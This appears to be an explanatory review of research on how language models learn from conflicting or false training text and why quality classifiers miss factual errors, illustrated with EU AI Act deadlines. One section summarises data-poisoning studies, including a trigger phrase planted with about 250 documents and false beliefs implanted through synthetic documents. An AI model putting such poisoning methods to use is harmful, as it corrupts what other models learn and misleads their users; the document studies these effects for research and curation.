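In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1) = 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the errors were split among fifty dates. When half the training text is correct, only a share above 50% is evidence that a model favours correct answers more than their frequency would explain.

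In the main experiment, a program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared in the training data twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For scattered errors, the program put a random slip into each wrong solution, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. For coherent errors, it applied one false rule to every problem of the same type. A problem had 12 possible slips on average, and Krestnikov could list them all, which makes the share computable.

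| Model size (parameters) | Share for the correct answer, scattered errors | Share for the correct answer, coherent errors | Pairwise score, scattered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

When the errors were scattered, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer, nine points more than copying would produce. The advantage looks about four times as large when measured by the pairwise score, which was 87.4%. On a second set of problems, built differently, a model of the same size assigned 59.4% to the correct answer.

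Small models give some probability to wrong answers that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't show that they preferred errors. On related problems with no errors in the training data, where the share should be 100%, the 3.5-million-parameter model scored 64.1% and the 86-million-parameter model 99.7%. On the second set of problems, models with 12 million or more parameters preferred correct answers, so the size at which this preference appears is uncertain.

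Against coherent errors, the models showed no preference for the truth at any size. The correct answer's share fell just under 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%. Krestnikov repeated the comparison on unseen problems with a newer model design, at sizes from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against scattered errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against coherent ones.

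Even when scattered errors outnumbered correct solutions, they did less damage than their share of the data would suggest. With four errors for every correct solution, a model that copied the proportions would give the correct answer 20% of the time, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1% of the time.

Scattered errors are at a disadvantage because a model has to memorise them one by one, whereas it can learn the correct rules once and apply them to every problem. A consistent false rule, however, is as easy to reuse as a true one. The first version of the paper built a broader theory on this idea, which treated training as a form of compression that favours whichever set of answers takes less information to describe. The theory predicted that more complicated false rules would do worse.

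Krestnikov withdraws that claim in the latest version. One experiment tested false rules that added an offset to a multiplication, with the offset taken from a list of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. If complexity made models less likely to follow a false rule, the correct answer's share should have risen as the list grew. At 86 million parameters, it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. Another experiment had seemed to support the theory because the pairwise score rose from 47% to 79% when the training data used two false rules instead of one. But the correct answer's share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the pairwise score rose because the errors were split between two rules. Krestnikov also withdraws the claims that models favour truth at every size and that coherent errors can push the correct answer below chance.

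The list with a single number is the one exception to the finding about coherent errors. Although it is one consistent false rule, the correct answer had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. The rule spoiled only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but an isolated falsehood may be at a disadvantage when the text around it follows the true rules. In a further experiment, solutions to problems with coherent errors also included steps that checked results across different kinds of problem, and models preferred the correct solution in 60.5% to 70.9% of pairs. This is only weak support for that explanation, because Krestnikov did not measure the share in that experiment.

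An error can also vary from case to case and still be predictable. In one set of experiments, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, a pattern the models could learn. The correct answer's share then fell to about 43% to 45%. It still beat the particular wrong answer used in training, and the low share might reflect less confidence in the arithmetic rather than a shift towards the false pattern. Legal commentary could contain similar errors. For example, a writer might always count a transition period from a law's publication when it actually runs from the law's entry into force. The wrong date would differ for each law, but the same rule would produce all of them.

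The difference also appeared in the answers that models wrote themselves. At 86 million parameters, models trained with scattered errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with coherent errors. Part of this gap may arise because scattered wrong answers split the remaining probability, which can leave the correct answer as the most likely one, but users still benefit from getting more correct answers.

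Krestnikov also altered 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In the coherent version, a program made the same substitutions throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered text preferred the original paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they again showed no preference for the truth. Random substitutions gave around 70%, but that figure can't be interpreted because there are too many possible false paragraphs to list, and a model that merely copied the proportions in its training data would prefer the original in nearly every pair.

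### A date copied from one memo

The experiments used mathematics and altered encyclopaedia text, so applying these results to law is an inference. For example, 100 documents might each say when the high-risk duties for recruitment software start. Forty give the current date, 2 December 2027, and 60 give a wrong one.

| The 60 wrong documents | Probability of the correct date | Probability of the leading wrong date | Most probable answer |
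|---|---|---|---|
| All repeat one memo's "2 August 2026" | 0.40 | 0.60 | Wrong |
| Give 12 different dates, five documents each | 0.40 | 0.05 | Correct |

The table assumes that the model only reproduces the proportions in its training data. Both rows contain the same amount of error, but a chatbot that gives its most probable answer would be wrong in the first and right in the second. Copying between documents is therefore harmful both because it adds false documents and because it concentrates them on one answer. Stale statements are likely to concentrate on one answer even without copying, because everyone who described the law accurately before the amendment gave the same date.

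Correct commentary can also be at a disadvantage because it has more to explain. There are now two dates, one for each group of high-risk systems. If 30 correct documents give the first date, 30 give the second, and 40 outdated ones give 2 August 2026, the outdated date is the most common continuation of "High-risk obligations apply from".

It's less clear that the extra nine points in favour of the truth would carry over to legal dates. A model can work out the answer to an equation from rules it has learned, but no rule would let it calculate that the EU's legislators chose 2 December 2027. If the advantage in the mathematical experiments depends on correct answers being predictable, it may be smaller or absent for legal dates. The effect of how often each version appears doesn't depend on this, since it follows from the loss formula.

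Collecting documents from many publishers should help dilute independent mistakes, but it would do little against an error that the publishers all took from the same memo. Krestnikov warns that coordinated errors would get past filters based on diversity. Deduplication would remove only some of the repetitions, since it misses paraphrases.

### How the text is written

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns the better-written version of a fact when two versions appear equally often. They used biographies of 1,000 fictional people, so no model could have learned the details beforehand. Each person had two conflicting sets of details, covering date and place of birth, university, subject studied and employer. For example, a newspaper-style text might give Olivia Hamilton's birthplace as Nanjing, while a text in the style of a novel gave it as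 Paris.

For each person, the researchers wrote five texts giving one version in one style and five giving the other version in another style. They then fine-tuned existing models on the biographies, giving them a short period of further training, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to plain sentences stating each version. A score of 50% would mean style made no difference.

| Comparison | Tests in which LLaMA-2-7B preferred the version in the style named first |
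|---|---|
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |

Other models showed the same tendency to different degrees. Pythia-6.9B favored the newspaper version over the social media version in 77.3% of tests, but correct spelling over poor spelling in only 53.3%. Two Chinese models, tested in Chinese, favored newspapers in 57.2% and 60.1% of tests. Larger Pythia models favored newspaper style more strongly.

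Because plain test sentences might resemble news more than fiction, Li and colleagues rewrote them in the style of a novel. The average preference for newspapers over novels barely changed, at 64.8%, but the results for particular details did. The preference fell from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for subjects studied, so it would be unwise to conclude from the 80.1% figure that style matters most for dates.

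The researchers propose that models learn to favour features that mark agreement with other text. News reports probably agree with the rest of the training data more often than novels do. A model could pick up this pattern in pretraining and then give more weight to a new claim written like a news report. On this account, the model uses formal style as a sign of agreement, and truth matters only to the extent that the agreeing texts are true.

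To test the idea, Li and colleagues tried to create a preference that no model could have had before. They invented two groups of newspapers and attributed biographies to them with phrases such as "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some people, they added biographies without a source, most of which agreed with the first group. For the others, the model saw only one biography from each group, and the two conflicted. The model preferred the first group's version for these other people, so it had carried over what it learned about the sources to people for whom it had no other evidence. When the added biographies instead supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference.

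The effect didn't depend on memorising names, since it also appeared when every biography cited the same invented newspaper and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. The preference developed gradually and levelled off around the tenth pass through the data.

The same method could undo an existing preference. When the added biographies supported newspaper and novel styles equally, the usual preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine out of ten supported the novels, the model came to prefer the novels' version. This is good evidence that agreement can cause a preference for a style, but it doesn't prove that preferences formed this way in pretraining. The researchers considered that too expensive to test.

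For law, the models' roughly equal preference for newspapers and scientific reports may matter more than their preference for either over social media. A law-firm memo and a regulation are both formal and correctly spelled, so a model might not favour the regulation on style. It could still favour the memo over an accurate forum post. If most formal commentary repeats an old deadline, that repetition would also reinforce the deadline. However, this study didn't include legal text, and regulations are worded differently from scientific reports.

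No one seems to have directly replicated the style comparison in pretraining. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) also trains a model on contradictory biographies, but it studies how the model represents the conflict internally. In the closest later test, *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on AI-written documents that supported a false claim. They then rewrote the documents to change how credible they looked. Whether the documents mentioned real experts and institutions, fictional ones, or none made no difference to how well the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the model adopt the claim somewhat less well on some tests, although this also made the documents more generic.

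When the researchers started with poor documents and improved one feature at a time, making the documents more consistent with the false account or more direct in stating it helped substantially, while making them look more realistic helped much less. All of these documents supported the same claim, so the experiment doesn't show which style would prevail if documents disagreed. It does suggest that putting a respected firm's name in a memo adds little by itself.

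Confident wording is different from direct wording, since a sentence can state a date directly and still include "probably". Researchers have hardly tested the effect of confident wording in training. Most related work concerns text in the user's prompt, which a model reads when it answers but doesn't permanently learn from. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed false claims in a prompt far more often when a seemingly credible source made them than when the user did. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) also found that the source affects which of two conflicting statements in a prompt a model accepts, but it presented the statements in tables to limit the effect of style. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) examines how models respond to different ways of expressing beliefs. Slocum and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that these findings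 apply to training. Whether a model learns "the duties apply from 2 August 2026" more readily than "the duties should apply from 2 August 2026" is still an open question.

### How many false documents it takes

Security researchers study a related problem called data poisoning, in which someone deliberately adds harmful or false text to training data. Their results are relevant to honest mistakes because a writer's intentions don't affect how the loss is calculated.

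In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, though 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

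The trigger phrase in the experiment had no established meaning, so no other documents taught the model to respond to it differently. A false statement about a well-known law has to compete with true ones, so the result doesn't show that 250 memos could change what a model learns about just any law. The experiment is closer to a case in which a few commentators wrote nearly everything about an obscure rule, but even then, producing gibberish in response to a phrase is different from stating a fact.

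Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied opinions about rival companies, such as whether Boeing is better than Airbus. They trained models from scratch with a small amount of text favouring one side, then tested them on new comparisons. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the chosen company 52.5% of the time without that text, 63.7% when the text made up 0.001% of training tokens, and 71.5% at 0.1%. Most of the effect disappeared after further training to follow instructions, when the last two figures fell to 53.6% and 54.0%, against 51.3% for the model trained without the added text. Smaller models kept more of the effect. Instruction training may therefore hide or weaken some of what a model learned in pretraining, though a preference between companies may fade more easily than a fact such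 as a date.

Replacing a factual belief seems to take more text. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models usually began to adopt a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Claims that contradicted basic science needed more, and the probability the original model gave a claim was a good predictor of how well the training would work. They also tested false news about events after the model's original training data ended, such as a claim that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group. Nothing in the original data contradicted these claims, and the model often treated them as plausible before any further training. The same applies to a recent change in the law, which suggests that models adopt false reports about new rules more readily than false reports about old ones.

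Are widely documented facts safer? In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of four models on a mix of true and false statements about 52 established facts, such as the atomic number of gold.

| False statements in the added text | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, reaching about 64% in the largest model |

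Typically, a further 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version. When the documents were split equally between the two versions, the true answer was therefore about as common as the false one, or more common. Answers about concrete facts that appear often in ordinary text shifted more than answers about specialised or dated facts, so familiarity did not clearly protect a fact.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct tests, the models then preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. But when a fixed program used their yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cards, it chose the false one only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after the same amount of truthful training. The program also made wrong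 choices on some facts that had passed the direct test. A tester who asks a chatbot one question about a law could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much a false belief affects its other work.

These experiments show that further training can change what a model has learned about even familiar facts, but they probably overstate how easily this would happen in ordinary pretraining. Churina and colleagues and Tian and Rizoiu added concentrated text to models that had already finished pretraining, as Waight and colleagues did with state media. During ordinary pretraining, a model keeps seeing pages that say Paris is the capital of France. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour. A few hundred false memos seem unlikely to change what a model learns about a famous law that many documents describe accurately.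 They could matter much more for a minor deadline that only a few dozen documents mention, although none of these experiments tested that case.

Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment comes closest to testing a governance fact. On 6 January 2020, police in New South Wales reported that 183 people had faced legal action during the bushfire season, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the added text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

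After training on the uncorrected posts, the model described arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected versions and 1 after training on neutral text. Most of the 15 answers came from prompts that never mentioned arson, and requests for a public briefing produced the claim in seven of nine cases. The model often repeated the story without the false number. In a further test, the researchers used the correct number, 24, but kept the misleading wording about arrests. A curator who checked only the figures would have approved these passages, but the model still learned from them to describe arson arrests.

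## Can quality classifiers tell accurate commentary from well-written commentary?

Quality classifiers don't check facts, and there is little evidence that they can distinguish a correct legal memo from an equally polished wrong one. The most direct test, which used news rather than law, detected no such ability.

### How a classifier is built

Developers train a quality classifier on two sets of documents, one they consider good and one of ordinary web pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the good set combined Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description, using 80 million words from each of the three good sources and 240 million words of ordinary web pages from Common Crawl.

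A program then turns each document into numbers. The simplest method counts words and short word sequences. Another uses a separate model to produce an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar topics and styles. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) used embeddings of 384 numbers in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*.

Next, the developers fit a formula that separates the two sets. A common choice is logistic regression:

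score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the document's numbers, each w is a weight, and b is a constant. Fitting adjusts the weights until good examples score close to 1 and ordinary pages close to 0. The classifier that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt identified the correct set for 91.7% of unseen texts.

Finally, the developers score every page and drop those below a cut-off. To keep a tenth of the pages, they set the cut-off at the score that 90% of a sample falls below.

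Suppose a 1,000-word memo gives the AI Act's deadline as 2 August 2026. Correcting it to 2 December 2027 changes two words. A classifier that counts words would change the score based on whether "August" and "2026" are more typical of Wikipedia than "December" and "2027", which has nothing to do with the AI Act. An embedding of the whole memo would probably change very little. The two versions should therefore get almost the same score, and a classifier can catch the error only if the wrong version also differs in some other way, such as sloppier writing.

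A curator could instead use memos that give the old deadline, 2 August 2026, as the bad examples. The classifier would then learn to mark down pages that contain that date, including the official 2024 text and correct memos explaining that the deadline had moved. The next amendment would require a new set of examples.

### What the examples and prompts reward

Newer datasets are often compared with two from 2024, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes how both work. DCLM's examples of good text are a collection of instructions with model answers, plus high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a model rates highly for educational value. Each approach removes around 90% of the data. Both reward clear explanation, so either could keep a clearly written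 memo that gives an outdated deadline. Forum votes probably add little check on accuracy, because few people who want a simple explanation of a law are likely to compare it with the official record.

Some developers have paid people to label the training examples. In *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a classifier on 25,000 web pages that annotators had marked as high, medium or low quality. Their guide defines high-quality text as "grammatically correct, well-written, coherent between sentences and paragraphs". It also includes useful content as a criterion, so an annotator who happened to know that a deadline had changed could mark down a memo that gave the old one, but the guide doesn't require annotators to check for such errors.

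Data curators now commonly have a large language model label a sample of pages, then train a smaller classifier to imitate its labels. The labelling model follows a written prompt, so the prompt largely determines what counts as quality. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 which of two texts was better on each of four criteria. The criterion closest to accuracy was "facts & trivia", which came with the instruction to "Prefer specific facts and obscure trivia over more common knowledge". They found that adding the word "trivia" helped the model choose facts about niche topics and fictional worlds. The criterion therefore measures how many specific statements a text contains, so a memo with six wrong dates could score as well as one with six correct dates.

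The prompt in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) uses a scale of 0 to 5, on which "Basic factual coverage or simple Q&A without deep explanation" gets only 2 or 3. A one-line forum reply that correctly gives the new deadline would probably score lower than a long, outdated analysis.

Some recent prompts mention accuracy, but it is not yet a standard criterion. The prompt in *Gaperon* (2025), a project that trained English and French models, includes "factual reliability and use of credible sources". *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had a model score documents on five scales, including "Fact Density / Accuracy". *CuraWeb* (2026), published two months later, does not name accuracy among its nine dimensions.

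| Filter or labels | What earns a high score | Accuracy named? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 filter | Resembling Wikipedia, books and popular web pages | No |
| DCLM | Resembling model answers and popular explanations | No |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational value | No |
| Parmar and colleagues | Grammar, coherence, complete sentences, useful content | No |
| Wettig and colleagues | Writing style, expertise needed, facts and trivia, educational value | No |
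| *Gaperon* | Several criteria, including content accuracy | Yes |
| *CuraWeb* | Writing, coherence, completeness, logic, knowledge, educational value, helpfulness, reasoning, safety | No |
| Cui and colleagues | Writing style, expertise, educational value, fact density and accuracy, efficiency | Yes |

Even when a prompt includes accuracy as a criterion, other criteria can outweigh it. Cui and colleagues combine their five scores into an overall score from 1 to 5. If the overall score were a simple average, a polished memo with the wrong deadline might get 5 on four scales and 1 for accuracy, averaging 4.2. A correct but clumsy forum post might get 5 for accuracy and 2 on the other scales, averaging 2.6. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) criticise this reliance on single scores, which they say has dominated data curation since FineWeb-Edu, and label 18 separate properties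 instead. With separate labels, a curator could set a minimum for accuracy alone, although this would help only if the accuracy label were reliable.

AI systems can also write the curation rules themselves. In *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*, Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026) had language models propose cleaning instructions, apply them to sample documents, score the results and revise the instructions over 30 rounds. They repeated this for eight categories of academic text, none specifically about law. In every category, the final instructions focused on removing noise and tidying formatting while preserving valuable content. Models trained on the resulting dataset, Darwin-CC, averaged 44.1 on 18 benchmarks, compared with 42.4 for DCLM and 36.5 for FineWeb-Edu. The scoring model used to revise the instructions compared each cleaned document with the original, so a wrong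 date that appeared in both would not look like a cleaning mistake.

### Can a labelling model judge a claim it has not looked up?

In Cui and colleagues' method, the labelling model receives the scoring guide and the document, so it can check a deadline only against the document's own evidence and what it learned in training. The document may show problems such as a lack of sources or two different deadlines for the same duty, but it can't show that the law changed after the author wrote it.

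A labelling model may learn enough in training to judge commentary on older, well-documented law. One such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, dates from 2025, so it could have learned of the SB 1047 veto and might mark down a blog post that treats the bill as law. But it can't have learned of the 2026 change to the AI Act's deadlines. If it rated two memos on those deadlines, it might well mark the outdated one as accurate and the correct one as wrong. *Gaperon*'s labelling model, Llama 3.1 70B, came out in the same month that the Official Journal published the Act, so its training text could have included only commentary written before publication.

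These mistakes would not cancel out across documents, because a labelling model that has learned the old date is likely to mark down every memo with the new one. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem either. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini labelled product data from online shops and agreed with itself in 99% of cases over five runs, but this consistency doesn't show that the labels were right. The model did no better than simple word matching at deciding whether two listings described the same product. It had a clear advantage only in spotting mislabelled brands, where it could use background knowledge. By analogy, a labelling model should be most useful for laws it already knows well, but later models are least likely to need help with those laws.

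Looking up the answer would probably help a lot, as summaries of fact-checks did in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's tests. But looking up each claim in billions of documents would take much more compute than reading each document once, and someone would have to choose the sources.

The small classifier also reproduces the labelling model's judgements imperfectly. *Gaperon*'s developers collected 500,000 labelled documents and trained a much smaller model to predict the overall quality label. It achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, of 75%. To reproduce a judgement that a memo has the wrong date, the small model would also need to know the right date. It can predict judgements about style from the text alone, so it will probably learn those much better. None of these projects reports a separate test of whether its labels identify false statements about law.

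### A test with reliable and unreliable news outlets

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether scores from the rebuilt GPT-3 classifier rise with factual reliability. They used an existing list of reliability ratings for news outlets to collect about 9,900 articles from high-rated outlets and 7,700 from low-rated ones. If the classifier's scores reflected factual accuracy, the articles from high-rated outlets should have scored higher.

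The researchers detected no difference between the two sets of scores. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of each group that falls below each score and measures the largest gap. If the two groups were identical, samples from them would show a gap at least as large as the one observed about 8.5% of the time (p = 0.085), which is above the usual 5% threshold for calling a difference real.

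The study was large, so a small sample probably doesn't explain its failure to find a difference. If the test used all 17,600 articles, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a gap of at most about two percentage points, at any cut-off, between the shares of articles the filter would keep from reliable and unreliable outlets. For example, a cut-off that kept 10% of the reliable outlets' articles would have kept between 8% and 12% of the unreliable outlets' articles.

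The ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish many accurate articles, so the test might have missed some ability to recognise individual false stories. It also used general news rather than legal commentary. Even so, the result is good evidence that looking like Wikipedia, a book or a popular web page is a poor guide to reliability. It also fits how the classifier was trained, since its makers never gave it examples of false but well-written text.

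Other features of an article did affect its score. The researchers applied the classifier to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools and analysed 10,000 of the opinion pieces in more detail.

| Feature of an opinion piece | Associated change in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| About Trump and the presidential election, compared with food and restaurants | +35 |
| About sports teams and games, compared with food and restaurants | +25 |
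| Twice as long | +9 |
| Uses "I", "we" or "you" | −5 |

These patterns would favour a law-firm memo over a forum post. The memo is longer and more impersonal, while a forum user is more likely to write "I called the election office and they told me…". If the effect of length carried over, a 1,600-word memo, which is four doublings longer than a 100-word post, would score about 35 points higher. That is a large extrapolation from school newspapers. None of these features depends on whether the author got the law right.

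The classifier also did poorly at recognising other kinds of quality. Among 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, its scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (r = 0.12), and the essay question predicted them much better than the marks did. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate how good products are scored far higher than essays about whether to travel in a group, a question that tends to draw out personal experience. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than both prize-winning non-fiction and amateur fan fiction.

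GPT-3's filter is now six years old, and a newer classifier might do better. The studies of newer classifiers cited above report benchmark scores, agreement with labels or demographic differences, but none reports repeating the comparison between reliable and unreliable outlets. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a review from May 2026, still relies on the 2022 study for its account of whose text such filters favour. Repeating the test would not be difficult, since *Data Caricatures* (2025) has already evaluated 16 filters, including QuRating and one that prompts a language model directly, in a study of African American Language. Researchers could run the same filters on pairs of legal memos that differ only in whether the deadline is right.

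### Why filtering still raises benchmark scores

Models trained on filtered data do better on tests of knowledge, which needs explaining if classifiers can't recognise accurate text. Nait Saada and colleagues scored pages from a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens, using several different sets of good examples, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the highest-scoring pages. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' results on ARC-Easy, a school science benchmark.

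With most sets of good examples, the models' loss on those examples fell as the filter became stricter but then rose again. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. This doesn't fit the usual explanation that a strict filter selects pages that resemble the good examples, because training on such pages should make models better at predicting those examples.

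The reason lies in what the score measures. A perfect classifier, trained on equal numbers of good examples and ordinary pages, would give each document

score = p(good) / [p(good) + p(web)],

where p(good) is how common such a document is among the good examples and p(web) is how common it is on the web. Suppose encyclopedia-style pages make up 10% of the good examples and 5% of the web, while worked exam solutions make up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. The encyclopedia pages score 0.67 and the exam solutions 0.91. The exam solutions rank higher even though they are ten times rarer among the good examples, because they are rarer still on the web.

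A strict filter therefore selects text that is unlike most web text and resembles only part of the good set. To confirm this, the researchers sorted the good examples into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest. The highest-scoring examples were also the most similar to the benchmark questions, which explains why benchmark scores rose.

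In another experiment, the researchers used a classifier to select the top 20% of the web dataset, then used those pages as the good examples for a second classifier and kept only the top 1%. A model trained on the top 20% scored 50.1%, while one trained on the top 1% scored 53.8%. Using the good examples to filter worked better than training on them directly, even though there were plenty of them.

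Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad data. This is valuable because most of the web is noisy, but a fluent memo with an outdated deadline isn't noise in this sense. Their explanation also suggests that using statutes as the good examples would not make a filter accurate, because the filter would favour pages that share the statutes' unusual wording, including the 2024 version of Article 113 and the vetoed SB 1047.

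Benchmarks can also lead developers to curate data in ways that make models less accurate about law and policy. Parmar and colleagues compared removing near-duplicates by keeping the copy from the older source with keeping the copy from the newer one. Keeping the older copy gave an average benchmark score of 60.5, against 58.9 for the newer, so they recommend it. But a memo and its corrected version may be near-duplicates that differ only in a date, and this rule would keep the uncorrected one. The benchmark scores would not show the error, because the benchmarks don't test knowledge of current law.

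Emami Gohari and colleagues made a similar choice about readability. One of their filters uses this formula, in which lower scores mean easier text:

readability score = (number of words + number of words with three or fewer characters) / number of sentences

On the readability measure, where higher scores mean harder text, "High-risk obligations apply from 2 August 2026" scores 8, and a statutory sentence with 100 words, 40 of them short, scores 140. The researchers allowed higher scores for science, education, technology and medicine, where good documents are often hard to read. They tried the same exception for news, politics and finance but dropped it because benchmark results got worse. This has a limited effect on official text, since their final recipe can still keep a hard-to-read document that passes the other checks. Still, results on a test of general knowledge can determine which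 political documents a model sees.

### Whose writing a filter removes

Quality filters change whose text a model learns from, even when they don't measure accuracy. In Gururangan and colleagues' data, school newspapers from rural, poorer and less educated areas received lower quality scores. Newspapers from an entirely rural county scored about 7 points lower than those from an entirely urban one, after controlling for education, house prices and school characteristics. The individual effects were modest, and together these factors explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

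This matters for facts about local government, because a county's rules on planning or early voting may appear in only a few dozen documents, many of them from small local publications. If a filter removes most of those, the remaining text may come from national websites that describe the usual rule elsewhere. No experiment has tested this, but a model trained on that text would make the kind of wrong guesses that chatbots made about state election rules.

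Newer filters have biases too. Wettig and colleagues used their ratings to select 10% of the pages from a collection of websites' "about" pages. An unbiased filter would have kept 10% of each group. Selecting for required expertise kept 15% of pages about law and 22% of pages by or about postdoctoral fellows, but only 6% of pages whose subject described herself as a "mommy". Selecting for writing style kept about 12% of pages from western and southern Europe and 8% from eastern and southern Asia. These figures come from random sampling weighted towards high scorers, and the differences were much larger when only the highest scorers were kept.

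In NVIDIA's analysis, Parmar and colleagues also found that law had one of the largest shares of high-quality pages by their definition, although it was among the rarest subjects on the web. This kind of filter is therefore likely to keep legal commentary as a whole, along with its errors.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured how often filters remove mentions of different groups of people. They applied two classifiers modelled on GPT-3's to pages from Common Crawl and linked the names on those pages to a database of 10.8 million people. They use "post-colonial" to mean people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

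| People mentioned | Removed by filter based on Wikipedia | Removed by filter based on popular web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Western men | 15.1% | 44.6% |
| Post-colonial men | 17.2% | 42.6% |
| Western women | 12.7% | 33.1% |
| Post-colonial women | 11.2% | 33.4% |

Both filters removed men's names more often than women's, whereas filters for offensive text mostly did the opposite. The choice of good examples made a large difference, since the second filter removed two to three times as much as the first. Neither was good at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all the sentences but about 90% of those that the offensive-text filters flagged. Quality scores were a poor substitute for measuring harm directly, as they were for measuring the reliability of news outlets.

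Evidence on whether quality classifiers add political bias is less clear. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset it examined. In the Pile, an older open dataset, 4.5% of documents leaned left and 1.8% right. In RefinedWeb, the figures were 3.1% and 1.4%. RefinedWeb's developers judged quality with simple rules rather than a classifier, so classifiers can't be the only cause of the imbalance. To measure the effect of classifiers, researchers would have to compare the same collection of pages before and after filtering.

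Changing the political mix of the data would not by itself correct factual errors about governance, since articles from either side can give the right date for a law.

### One million pages about a law

A filter can reduce the number of errors without reducing their share, or even while increasing it. Suppose 50,000 of one million pages about a law, or 5%, contain an error, and a filter keeps the 100,000 pages with the highest scores.

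Suppose 50,000 of a million pages about a law misstate it, and a quality filter keeps the tenth of the pages with the highest scores. If the score is unrelated to accuracy, the filter keeps about 5,000 wrong pages and 95,000 correct ones. It removes nine-tenths of the errors, but 5% of the remaining pages are still wrong. A model that learns from the proportions in its data would be no more accurate on this law than one trained on all the pages.

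Suppose a corpus contains 200,000 polished memos and 800,000 plain forum posts, and 5% of these pages are wrong. Of the 50,000 wrong pages, 40,000 are memos, because many law firms copied one outdated article. A quality filter that favours polished writing keeps 45% of the memos and 1.25% of the posts. It retains 90,000 memos, 18,000 of them wrong, and 10,000 posts, 125 of them wrong. Filtering therefore raises the share of wrong pages from 5% to 18.1%.

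The same filter would help if careful writers were also careful about facts, for example if only 2,000 of the errors were in the memos and the other 48,000 were in the posts.

| Where the errors are | Wrong pages kept | Error share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the score | 5,000 | 5% |
| Mostly in polished memos | 18,125 | 18.1% |
| Mostly in plain forum posts | 1,500 | 1.5% |

All three results follow from one formula:

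(wrong / correct) after = (wrong / correct) before × (share of wrong pages kept / share of correct pages kept)

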